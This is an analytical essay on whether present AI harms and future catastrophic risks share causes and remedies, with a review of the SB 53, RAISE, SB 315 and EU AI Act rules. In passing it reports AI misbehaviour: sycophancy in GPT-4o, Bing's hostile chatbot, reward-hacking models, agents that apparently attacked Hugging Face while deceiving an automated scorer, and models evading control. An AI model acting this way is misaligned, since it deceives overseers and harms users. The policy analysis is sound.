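A faulty objective does damage only once an organisation decides to use the system that pursues it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. People who explain AI harms by incentives and institutions study the pressures behind such decisions. If the same pressures also distort decisions about far more capable systems, present harms and future risks could share a cause even where the technical faults are unrelated.

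Brauner and Chan used this explanation to answer the distraction claim in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME. In 2023 they had helped draft and collect signatures for a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The most common complaint was that the statement distracted from present harms. They replied that present harms and extinction risk have "common root causes". One is that it is technically hard to make a system do what its designers intend, which they illustrate with the hospital program and its proxy objective. The other is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability.

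That second cause is easier to assess as four separate premises: developers compete to release early, other people bear much of the harm when a system fails, outsiders cannot inspect the systems, and a few firms hold most of the power. Each of these conditions counts as a shared cause only if removing it would reduce both a present harm and a future risk.

### Competition, unpaid costs, secrecy and power

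The chatbot that Microsoft released with its search engine Bing in early 2023 threatened and insulted users. Brauner and Chan blame a rushed launch. They do not show that a slower one would have gone better, but longer testing tends to find such conspicuous faults. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, expect haste to become more dangerous if companies or states race to build a system with human-level general intelligence, because the race would reward developers for skimping on safety. Less competition would probably reduce both problems, though the extra time would help only developers who spent it on testing and knew what to look for.

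Organisations without competitors can also make hasty decisions. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration, for example, replaced human judgement with AI-generated risk profiles to improve efficiency. It then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded repayments that pushed them into poverty.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Suppose a company expects to gain B from releasing a system early. The system has a probability p of failing and causing damage L, and the company would have to pay for a share s of that damage. If the company considers only its own interests, it will release the system whenever B > s × p × L, although the total expected damage is p × L. With a 1 per cent chance of failure and damage of $20 billion, the expected damage is $200 million. A company that expects to gain $50 million and would pay for a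 tenth of the damage expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the system, but it would wait if it had to pay for all of the damage.

The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe, except that a company cannot lose more than it owns. As the possible damage grows, the company could pay for a smaller share of it, and after human extinction nobody could collect anything. Laws that make developers liable for harm would therefore weaken the incentive behind many present harms but do less about the gravest future risks.

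Secrecy, like technical opacity, mainly delays the discovery of problems, so openness helps only where somebody has the authority to act. By 2021 Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. Emails that VICE News released showed Ring employees advising the police on how to persuade reluctant residents to hand over footage. Residents who did not know about this coaching could not object to it. Similarly, dangerous behaviour by future AI systems could first appear inside a company, where nobody else can see it. Brauner and Chan point out that independent auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition, and they expect auditors to be able to catch systems that copy themselves or undermine human control. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records might have acted on the warning signs that the company missed before its agents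 attacked Hugging Face.

That authority may be weak when the firms are very powerful. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law that would make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets' use of its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, before the parties reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021, which would rank it 54th among countries by gross domestic product. The comparison overstates Alphabet's size, because domestic product counts only the value a country adds, while revenue counts everything a company sells. Still, the dispute shows that a firm can put pressure on an elected government over a law, and a firm could do the same over a rule on dangerous models.

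Smaller firms would have less leverage in both cases. However, a government that split the leading AI company into five would also add four competitors to the race. If it allowed a monopoly, it would end the race among developers but leave one firm stronger than before. Competition and concentrated power may each be a cause of both present harms and future risks, but Brauner and Chan's phrase "common root causes" obscures the fact that a reform that weakens one can strengthen the other.

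### Is concentrated power behind all the main harms?

Some campaigners treat concentrated power as the source of every major harm from AI. In their view, a handful of companies make decisions that affect most of humanity without consulting it. These companies impose bad decisions on people who cannot refuse them if the systems are crude, and risk everyone's survival if the systems are close to superintelligence. Because the same companies are responsible in either case, they argue, people who disagree about what AI will become can still work together to restrain them.

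This argument does not depend on a forecast, which is an advantage in a field that disagrees so much about forecasts. Its weakness is that powerful organisations are involved in almost every large harm, so their involvement cannot explain why one system failed and another worked. A powerful organisation was involved in the Dutch benefits scandal, the doorbell partnerships and the attack on Hugging Face, but powerful organisations were also behind the tobacco industry's long campaign against public health policy, which did not need AI.

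It also doesn't determine the remedy. A government could reduce the power of AI companies by breaking them up, taxing them, nationalising them, halting their research or forcing them to publish their models. These measures have different and sometimes opposite effects. Publishing a model takes power from its maker and gives it to everyone, including anyone who wants help making a pathogen. Nationalisation gives the model to a state that may already use AI to watch its citizens.

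A defender could reply that many political movements have agreed on an opponent before agreeing on a measure. That may be enough to start a coalition, but testing for a shared cause requires naming a power that somebody could take away, such as a company's power to release a model without any outsider's consent. If Microsoft had lacked that power in 2023, an outsider could have delayed the Bing chatbot, and the same consent requirement would apply to a much more dangerous system later. The institutional argument is convincing when the power is this specific and becomes less so as "power" is defined more broadly.

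### Catastrophe by accumulation

Competition could produce both an abusive chatbot now and an uncontrollable machine later, even if the chatbot played no part in the later disaster. But present harms could also help cause a future catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this second possibility for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

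Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh describes an alternative, the accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's capacity to recover until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This does not require any single system to be superintelligent or to reach into every part of the economy. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

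Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and criminals can get into critical networks through insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and old disinformation obstructs every attempt to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate.

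The scenario shows how the parts could fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. The chance of collapse is the chance of a large shock multiplied by the chance that society fails to recover from it. Suppose a shock has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in some period and society would fail to recover from one shock in a hundred. The chance of collapse is then 0.1 per cent. If years of damage to trust and institutions raise the failure rate to three in a hundred, the chance of collapse triples, even though shocks are no more likely. Most of the present harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario make recovery less likely in this way, while the insecure devices also make the shock itself more likely. She chose harms that could affect whole systems and does not claim that every social harm matters for human survival.

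### One chain, link by link

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had argued two years earlier that AI already in use can raise existential risk without superintelligence. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that may not be a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use or develop weapons of mass destruction.

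Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map routes from current AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, uncontrolled AI and permanent repressive government. Tension between states, which an AI arms race would increase, affects five of the six sources of risk on the map. Surveillance of citizens affects only one, permanent repressive government. They acknowledge that the number of routes is a poor guide to how much risk each one adds. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as faster vaccine design, which would make pandemics less dangerous. The map can therefore show that AI adds to certain risks in some ways, but not that it increases them on balance.

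The path from a weakened information system to a failed pandemic response is one of the easiest to follow, because COVID-19 partly tested it. The table lists each step, the support Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer for it, and the main doubt that remains.

| Link | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems that maximise engagement spread false and angry material | Good: in 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users and prime them for disinformation | How much of the spread comes from the algorithm and how much from users' own choices |
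| False material reduces trust in health authorities | Partial: waves of falsehoods and vaccine conspiracy theories accompanied COVID-19 | Whether falsehoods create distrust or distrustful people seek them out |
| Distrustful people refuse vaccines, masks and quarantine, and more people die | Argued as likely, without a measurement | The size of the effect |
| Similar refusal lets a much deadlier disease overwhelm governments | No direct evidence | Whether people would cooperate more if the danger were greater |
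| Civilisation never recovers | No direct evidence | Whether any collapse would be permanent |

Evidence supports the early links in the chain but not the ones closest to catastrophe. The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had an even chance of holding once the one before it had held, the whole chain would hold one time in 32. Other chains, such as the one in which a misinformed public rejects measures against climate change, add to the total risk. Work on the early links is worthwhile even if the later ones never follow, because preventing deaths in an ordinary epidemic is good whether or not a civilisation-ending disease ever appears.

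Chatbots have since added another way into this chain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to a distorted view of reality, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were substantially more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and sometimes wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

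Sharma and colleagues found that the prevalence of disempowerment potential rose over the period they examined. This is direct evidence about a present harm, and even a low rate can affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. But they measured only potential, in one company's product, and did not track whether distorted beliefs changed anyone's vote or led anyone to refuse a vaccine. Their findings therefore support the first step in the chain but provide no evidence for the later ones.

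### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden shock nor a machine that seeks power. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote it, later worked on the study of Claude conversations. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, through votes and purchases, and because these systems depend on people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to attack a crowd.

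If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments depend less on people. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind their rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues see a precedent in oil-funded states, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without having to bargain with taxpayers. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but decide very little. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and other necessities. All of this could happen while the economy grows and AI systems do what their owners ask.

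This argument only partly passes the test for a causal chain, although people often cite it as a case of present harms adding up. Competition to replace human work drives the process it describes, and replacement could continue for years before it noticeably hurt anyone. Losing a job to AI is a present harm, but a generous pension would repair that harm without restoring lost influence. Competition is therefore better described as a shared cause of unemployment in the near term and disempowerment later.

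One example in the paper does connect a present harm to later systems. Users and journalists published the Bing chatbot's hostile conversations, which became part of the training data for new models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now easily slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the damage small, but the case shows how a faulty product can influence later ones through its effect on culture. Earlier writers on causal chains mostly had to imagine this route.

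*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a sequence in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management has to take place downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and by meeting people's needs. The paper treats this support as ordinary social policy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that state support solves the economic problem by creating a political one, since citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The hardest practical question is whether that government would stay responsive. Oil states are a discouraging precedent, but many were never democracies, and an established democracy might behave differently. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on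 AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic procedures, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. In his reading, they model only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that slows or reverses a trend. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence seems unlikely because institutions differ. The European Union's labour protections, for example, might absorb a shock that would cause unrest in the United States. He adds that people act on what they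 expect, so fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before it arrives.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh's emphasis is fair. She allows for temporary recoveries and lists the limits of stabilising feedback among the open questions, but they play little part in her scenario. However, Jedlička's historical evidence is weaker than his argument requires. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their revolts show that resistance is likely but leave open whether it works. The historical comparison may also fail because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, earlier governments needed human police and soldiers to put down a revolt, and a government with automated surveillance and weapons might not. On differences between countries, they warn that those that protect human influence may become poorer and weaker than those that do not. Jedlička accepts that some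 paths could end in disempowerment, but his objection removes the impression that this is the default outcome.

### Can anyone test it, and is it still existential?

The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses existential risk from AI as speculation that no evidence could refute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument that claims without testable hypotheses are not science, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and needs extraordinary proof, which nobody has supplied. He is objecting to predictions of uncontrollable superintelligence. The accumulative version is less open to this objection in one respect, because researchers can already study many of its early steps. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track labour's share of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely read material that people still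 write, and the complexity of legislation. If AI took over a large part of the world's work and these measures barely moved, that would count against their theory.

The claim that such changes add up to a catastrophe is much harder to test. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that the cumulative effects of many small disruptions are too complex to track by arguing that complexity is an advantage, because her model is closer to reality than the paperclip machine and shows researchers what to monitor. But being realistic about complexity does not make a prediction testable. Monitoring can provide evidence against the hypothesis only if someone specifies beforehand what level of damage would be critical, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later work. Until they are set, a believer can interpret every setback as accumulation and every improvement as a temporary recovery. She proposes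 computer simulations of the feedback between systems, which would at least require researchers to state their assumptions.

Another objection is that the accumulative hypothesis stretches the word "existential" to cover everything. Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event and expressly excludes a series of events that are bad only in total. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was so tightly connected, and she cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast, but societies kept functioning, so it is poor evidence that such shocks do the permanent damage that "existential" is supposed to imply.

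Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version, in which present harms accumulate into a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is nearly as useful to governments, because a disaster that killed millions and took decades to repair would justify almost any of the precautions she recommends. Calling such disasters "existential" would not persuade anyone who ranks problems by their effect on humanity's whole future, and it would encourage researchers to present discrimination as a step towards collapse to have it taken seriously. Nobody has shown how the hospital program could contribute to a collapse, and the patients it overlooked needed care whether or not it could.

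## Which remedies serve both, and which help one at the expense of the other?

Two harms with unrelated causes can still respond to the same measure. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024), a Lawfare article by three law professors, argues that serious present harms and future risks both call for public oversight at every major stage of an AI system's life, from design and training through deployment and later changes by developers. Amazon's hiring algorithm, for example, marked women down because it had learned from records in which the company mostly hired men. A check before deployment could have caught this bias, and a regulator could also check an advanced system for a badly specified objective before release.

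Tokson and colleagues argue that amending an existing law against present harms to cover new dangers is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy. They accept that many particular uses of AI need their own rules, but they see little reason to think that work on one category of risk will impede work on another.

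The argument is stronger for the institutions and procedures of oversight than for what that oversight covers. An office that can demand documents about weapons could also demand documents about bias, but only if the law authorizes it to do so.

### What carries over from one harm to the other

In an independent audit or test, people who do not profit from the result examine a system or the company behind it. Two such audits, ProPublica's reporting on reoffending scores and Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the hospital program, reported bias in software already in use. The counterpart for future risk is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would allow serious harm. Tokson and colleagues think that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, serves both purposes, because testers looking for toxic output also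 learn how the model reacts to unfamiliar situations, how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

That is true of chatbots, but many tests have only one use. Comparing error rates for Black and white defendants does not help an auditor assess pathogen risks. An auditor's access to the system, independence from the company and right to report findings transfer better than the tests do. A law that grants these for one kind of harm also establishes much of what auditors need for the other, as long as it does not restrict the questions they may ask.

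Incident reports are most useful when there are many of them to compare. One Dutch family wrongly accused of benefit fraud might have been the victim of a clerical error, but a register of several hundred such cases would have pointed to the risk profiles as the cause. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so near misses are the best substitute, and airlines have long reported them for the same reason. The warning signs that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face were near misses. A reporting duty helps with future risk if it covers minor events like these and the office that receives the reports has enough staff to look for patterns.

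Some dangers are visible only to employees, and whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish or silence those who report them. For example, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. Staff will probably also be the first to notice if an unreleased model begins to evade its controls. One law could cover both situations, but it has to protect the people who know about the dangers and cover the subjects they would report. The workers who label data or read violent text know most about the harm in that work, and many of them work for contractors, so a law that protects only the developer's own staff would leave them out.

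Liability compensates victims and makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Tokson and colleagues hope, for example, that liability for accidents with self-driving cars would encourage developers to test models carefully in new environments. With present harms, the usual obstacle is proof. A rejected job applicant has to find out that a program was involved and then show that it treated her unfairly. If a criminal uses a model's advice to cause a deadly catastrophe, a court has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation than the company itself has, though no insurer could cover the largest accidents.

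Documentation duties require a developer to record what a system is for, what data it learned from, how it performed in tests and where it should not be used. If a hospital had read that the program predicted costs, it could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of illness. For a frontier model, the record lets outsiders compare what the company promised before release with what it did. In both cases, the benefit depends on who decides what the document must include. Unless the law requires developers to compare error rates across groups, a developer that has never done so has nothing to disclose about them.

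Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. It could reveal that a credit model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, or that an advanced model has a hidden aim. The experiments on reward hacking strengthen the case for using it against future risk, because some of the models behaved worse than their stated opinions or standard test results suggested. Examining a model's internal state would avoid relying on either. But no such method is yet dependable for the largest models, and many present harms, such as the hospital program's bias, are discovered without one. Of the six remedies, interpretability has the benefits that lean most towards future risk.

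### How the laws define the harm

Legislators decide how much of this carries over when they define the harm a law addresses. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The first was California's SB 53, and AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the full text. The act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

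Those duties concern "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
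- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats the definition and both thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315.

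This definition would not cover a frontier model that ranked Black applicants lower for every job in the country, or the Dutch benefits scandal, which involved no weapon, cyberattack or runaway model. It also leaves out several of the future risks that researchers take most seriously. The words "single incident" exclude the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes and the gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Another clause excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include many of the steps toward a repressive state. Because these laws are about sudden disasters, their remedies reduce present harms only incidentally.

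The European Union's AI Act is broader. It places duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model, so discrimination could qualify. But the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance focuses more narrowly. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It leaves signatories to work out whether their models pose others, such as a risk to fundamental rights.

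| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but developers must evaluate their models |
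| Whistleblower rules | For staff who handle critical risks | None in the act | For staff who handle critical risks | General EU whistleblower law |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

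The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start of 2027 as the effective date for the whole Illinois law, but the law's text postpones its two most demanding duties, the published safety framework and the audit, until 2028.

New York's act took longer to settle than the others. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The new office that will enforce it hired its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state has since opened a registration portal, and according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), its attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new centre at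 Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers.

### What the laws made of the remedies

Independent audit requirements had difficulty passing in all three legislatures. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, with the delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. New York's bill also originally required audits, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that without audits California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers'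 tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Illinois kept the audit duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from disclosure to verification. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the company can require the work to be done on its premises and forbid copying. These are good conditions for any audit, but the auditor's task here is to determine whether the company complied with the act's rules on catastrophic risk, chiefly by following its own safety framework. An auditor who found racial bias would have no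 duty to report it, and one who thought the framework too weak might still have to certify compliance.

The frameworks also give large developers a reason to promise less, because all three states can fine them for breaking their own published frameworks. The acts partly offset this incentive by requiring a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The penalty clauses do not mention smaller frontier developers, even though these developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

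SB 53 sets too high a threshold for incident reporting. It defines a "critical safety incident" as the theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of 2026, killed and injured nobody. It could count only under the deception clause, and even that is arguable, because the agents apparently tried to deceive an automatic scorer rather than people. If this incident may not qualify, the definition will cover few near misses. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether a company has filed one.

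The whistleblower sections of the Californian and Illinois acts protect only a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on their state's general whistleblower laws, as do all employees in New York. The New York and Illinois acts expressly give victims no new right to sue, but they leave existing remedies in place, so a person harmed by a frontier model can still sue under the ordinary law of negligence or discrimination.

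The acts develop documentation further than any other remedy. Before or when it releases a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The reports do not have to describe the training data or compare errors between groups of users. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the Californian and New York frameworks as identical, although New York's wording adds that the developer must describe its methods "in detail".

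The laws adopt about half of what Tokson and colleagues propose. They cover most stages of a model's life, much as the professors wanted, but leave design largely to the developer. The definitions apply once a developer starts training, the transparency report is due by release, a substantially modified version needs a new report, and later fine-tuning counts towards the compute threshold. But all of this applies only to one short list of harms. The acts also omit the government prescreening that the professors suggested. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained that the version of RAISE passed by New York's legislature in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text contains no such ban.

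Their political prediction has done better in New York. In October 2026 Hochul signed a separate law to protect minors from chatbots, which restricts emotionally manipulative and sycophantic answers from June 2027. The state has thus passed two laws within a year of each other, one addressing a fault much like GPT-4o's and the other addressing catastrophe. That fits the claim that the two goals do not impede each other, but it doesn't show that either law helped the other pass.

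### A fraud model and a frontier model

A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, covers very different systems from a rule based on how a system is used. Suppose a welfare office trains a model with 10,000 adjustable weights to score claimants for fraud, going through a million old claims a hundred times. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per weight for each example, which gives 6 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. A laptop could do that in minutes. If an AI company trains a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion fragments of text, the total is 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is just over the threshold in the three American states, which is about 17 trillion times the fraud model's total.

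The fraud model could wrongly accuse thousands of people, yet no plausible change to the threshold would cover it. A rule based on how a system is used would cover it. For example, the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who receives essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems will have to check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, though the EU has postponed the start of these duties. California requires much less. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in its summary of existing law, describes an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy. Listing the fraud model there would disclose that it exists but would not test it.

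Rules based on how an AI system is used miss the danger from what a frontier model can do for any user. Answering general questions does not count as a high-risk use, and a person who wants to make a pathogen will not register that purpose with anyone.

| Rule | Small fraud model | Frontier model in general use | Fraud scoring built on the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State compute threshold | Misses it | Catches it | Catches the model, for catastrophic risk only |
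| EU compute threshold | Misses it | Catches it | Catches the model, for systemic risk |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Catch it | Miss it | Catch the scoring |
| California's inventory | Catches it if a state agency uses it | Misses it | Catches the scoring if a state agency uses it |

In the last column both kinds of rule apply, but neither addresses the harm that the other targets. The company tests for weapons knowledge, while the welfare office checks for bias that could lead the system to wrongly flag a claimant.

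Each rule can also miss cases it was meant to cover. Training computation is a proxy for danger, so a developer can stay under a computation threshold and still build a dangerous model. One way is distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the act as first signed covered distilled models if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, but that clause is missing from the final text. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and the act requires a yearly review of the definitions from 2027. Whether a rule about use applies can depend on how someone describes the use. A vendor has reason to present its fraud scores as background information for an official, even if the official always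 follows them.

### Publishing models and publishing test results

Compute thresholds and rules about use leave gaps but do not conflict. Other pairs of measures do conflict, most sharply over the publication of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model.

Publishing model weights serves outside scrutiny, privacy and competition. Much of the evidence on reward hacking exists because companies published weights. Shen's experiments needed them, and so did Jose and Stastny's check on what Anthropic had reported about its own systems. Without capable open models, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own reports. A hospital can run a published model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a small firm can build a product on one without asking a rival for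 access.

Developers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers under its control. Copies of published weights stay on private machines, where users can train away a model's refusals and nobody monitors what they ask. Tokson and colleagues call open-source development hard to regulate and list deterring it among the possible benefits of laws on immediate harms. Anyone who thinks concentrated power is the underlying problem would see that effect as a drawback.

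The two sides mainly disagree about how much a published model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine or an older model. For most models the addition is small, and the case for publication is stronger. But if a model can give a novice expert-level help with a weapon, a single user may be enough to cause a disaster, and later scrutiny cannot undo the release. For models that capable, giving vetted researchers private access to the weights would keep much of the scrutiny that publication brings, but none of the competition. The state acts do not forbid release, though they require developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU exempts openly published models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

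Publishing test results can also create risks. A detailed account of how testers got a model to provide a step in making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one. The three acts let a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the reason where it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. California's legislature exempted incident reports from public disclosure, saying that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also report embarrassing events sooner if they expect the reports to stay confidential.

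Present harms, however, have often come to light through publicity. The people who suffered from the reoffending scores or from Ring's arrangements with the police had no part in any confidential process. Publishing a hospital program's error rates does not help an attacker, so the danger of disclosure is no reason to withhold most of what an ethics researcher would want to see. The trade-secret exception could still cover such figures.

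In Illinois, even the attorney general gets access to the audit report "with redactions", although another clause of the act allows for the possibility that the state will receive an unredacted copy. California will publish yearly summaries of incidents without the companies' names, but so few companies are covered that the summaries may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials check a company's account, but it would not help the public check the officials.

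Much of this conflict would disappear if the law distinguished between a test's results and its methods. A developer can disclose that a model failed a weapons test, who ran the test and how the company responded, while withholding the prompts that produced the failure. There is rarely a reason to withhold the results or methods of bias tests.

### Watching users and licensing developers

A company that wants to stop misuse of a closed model has to look at how people use it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign, which it had detected by monitoring accounts. Legislators have considered similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), would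 have required these companies to check their customers' identities and, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model.

The objection to monitoring is that it builds up the kind of record that leads to a loss of privacy. Tokson and colleagues point out that machine learning can already infer private matters from data that looks innocuous, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics directly. Ring's example shows how readily a company can make an arrangement with the police.

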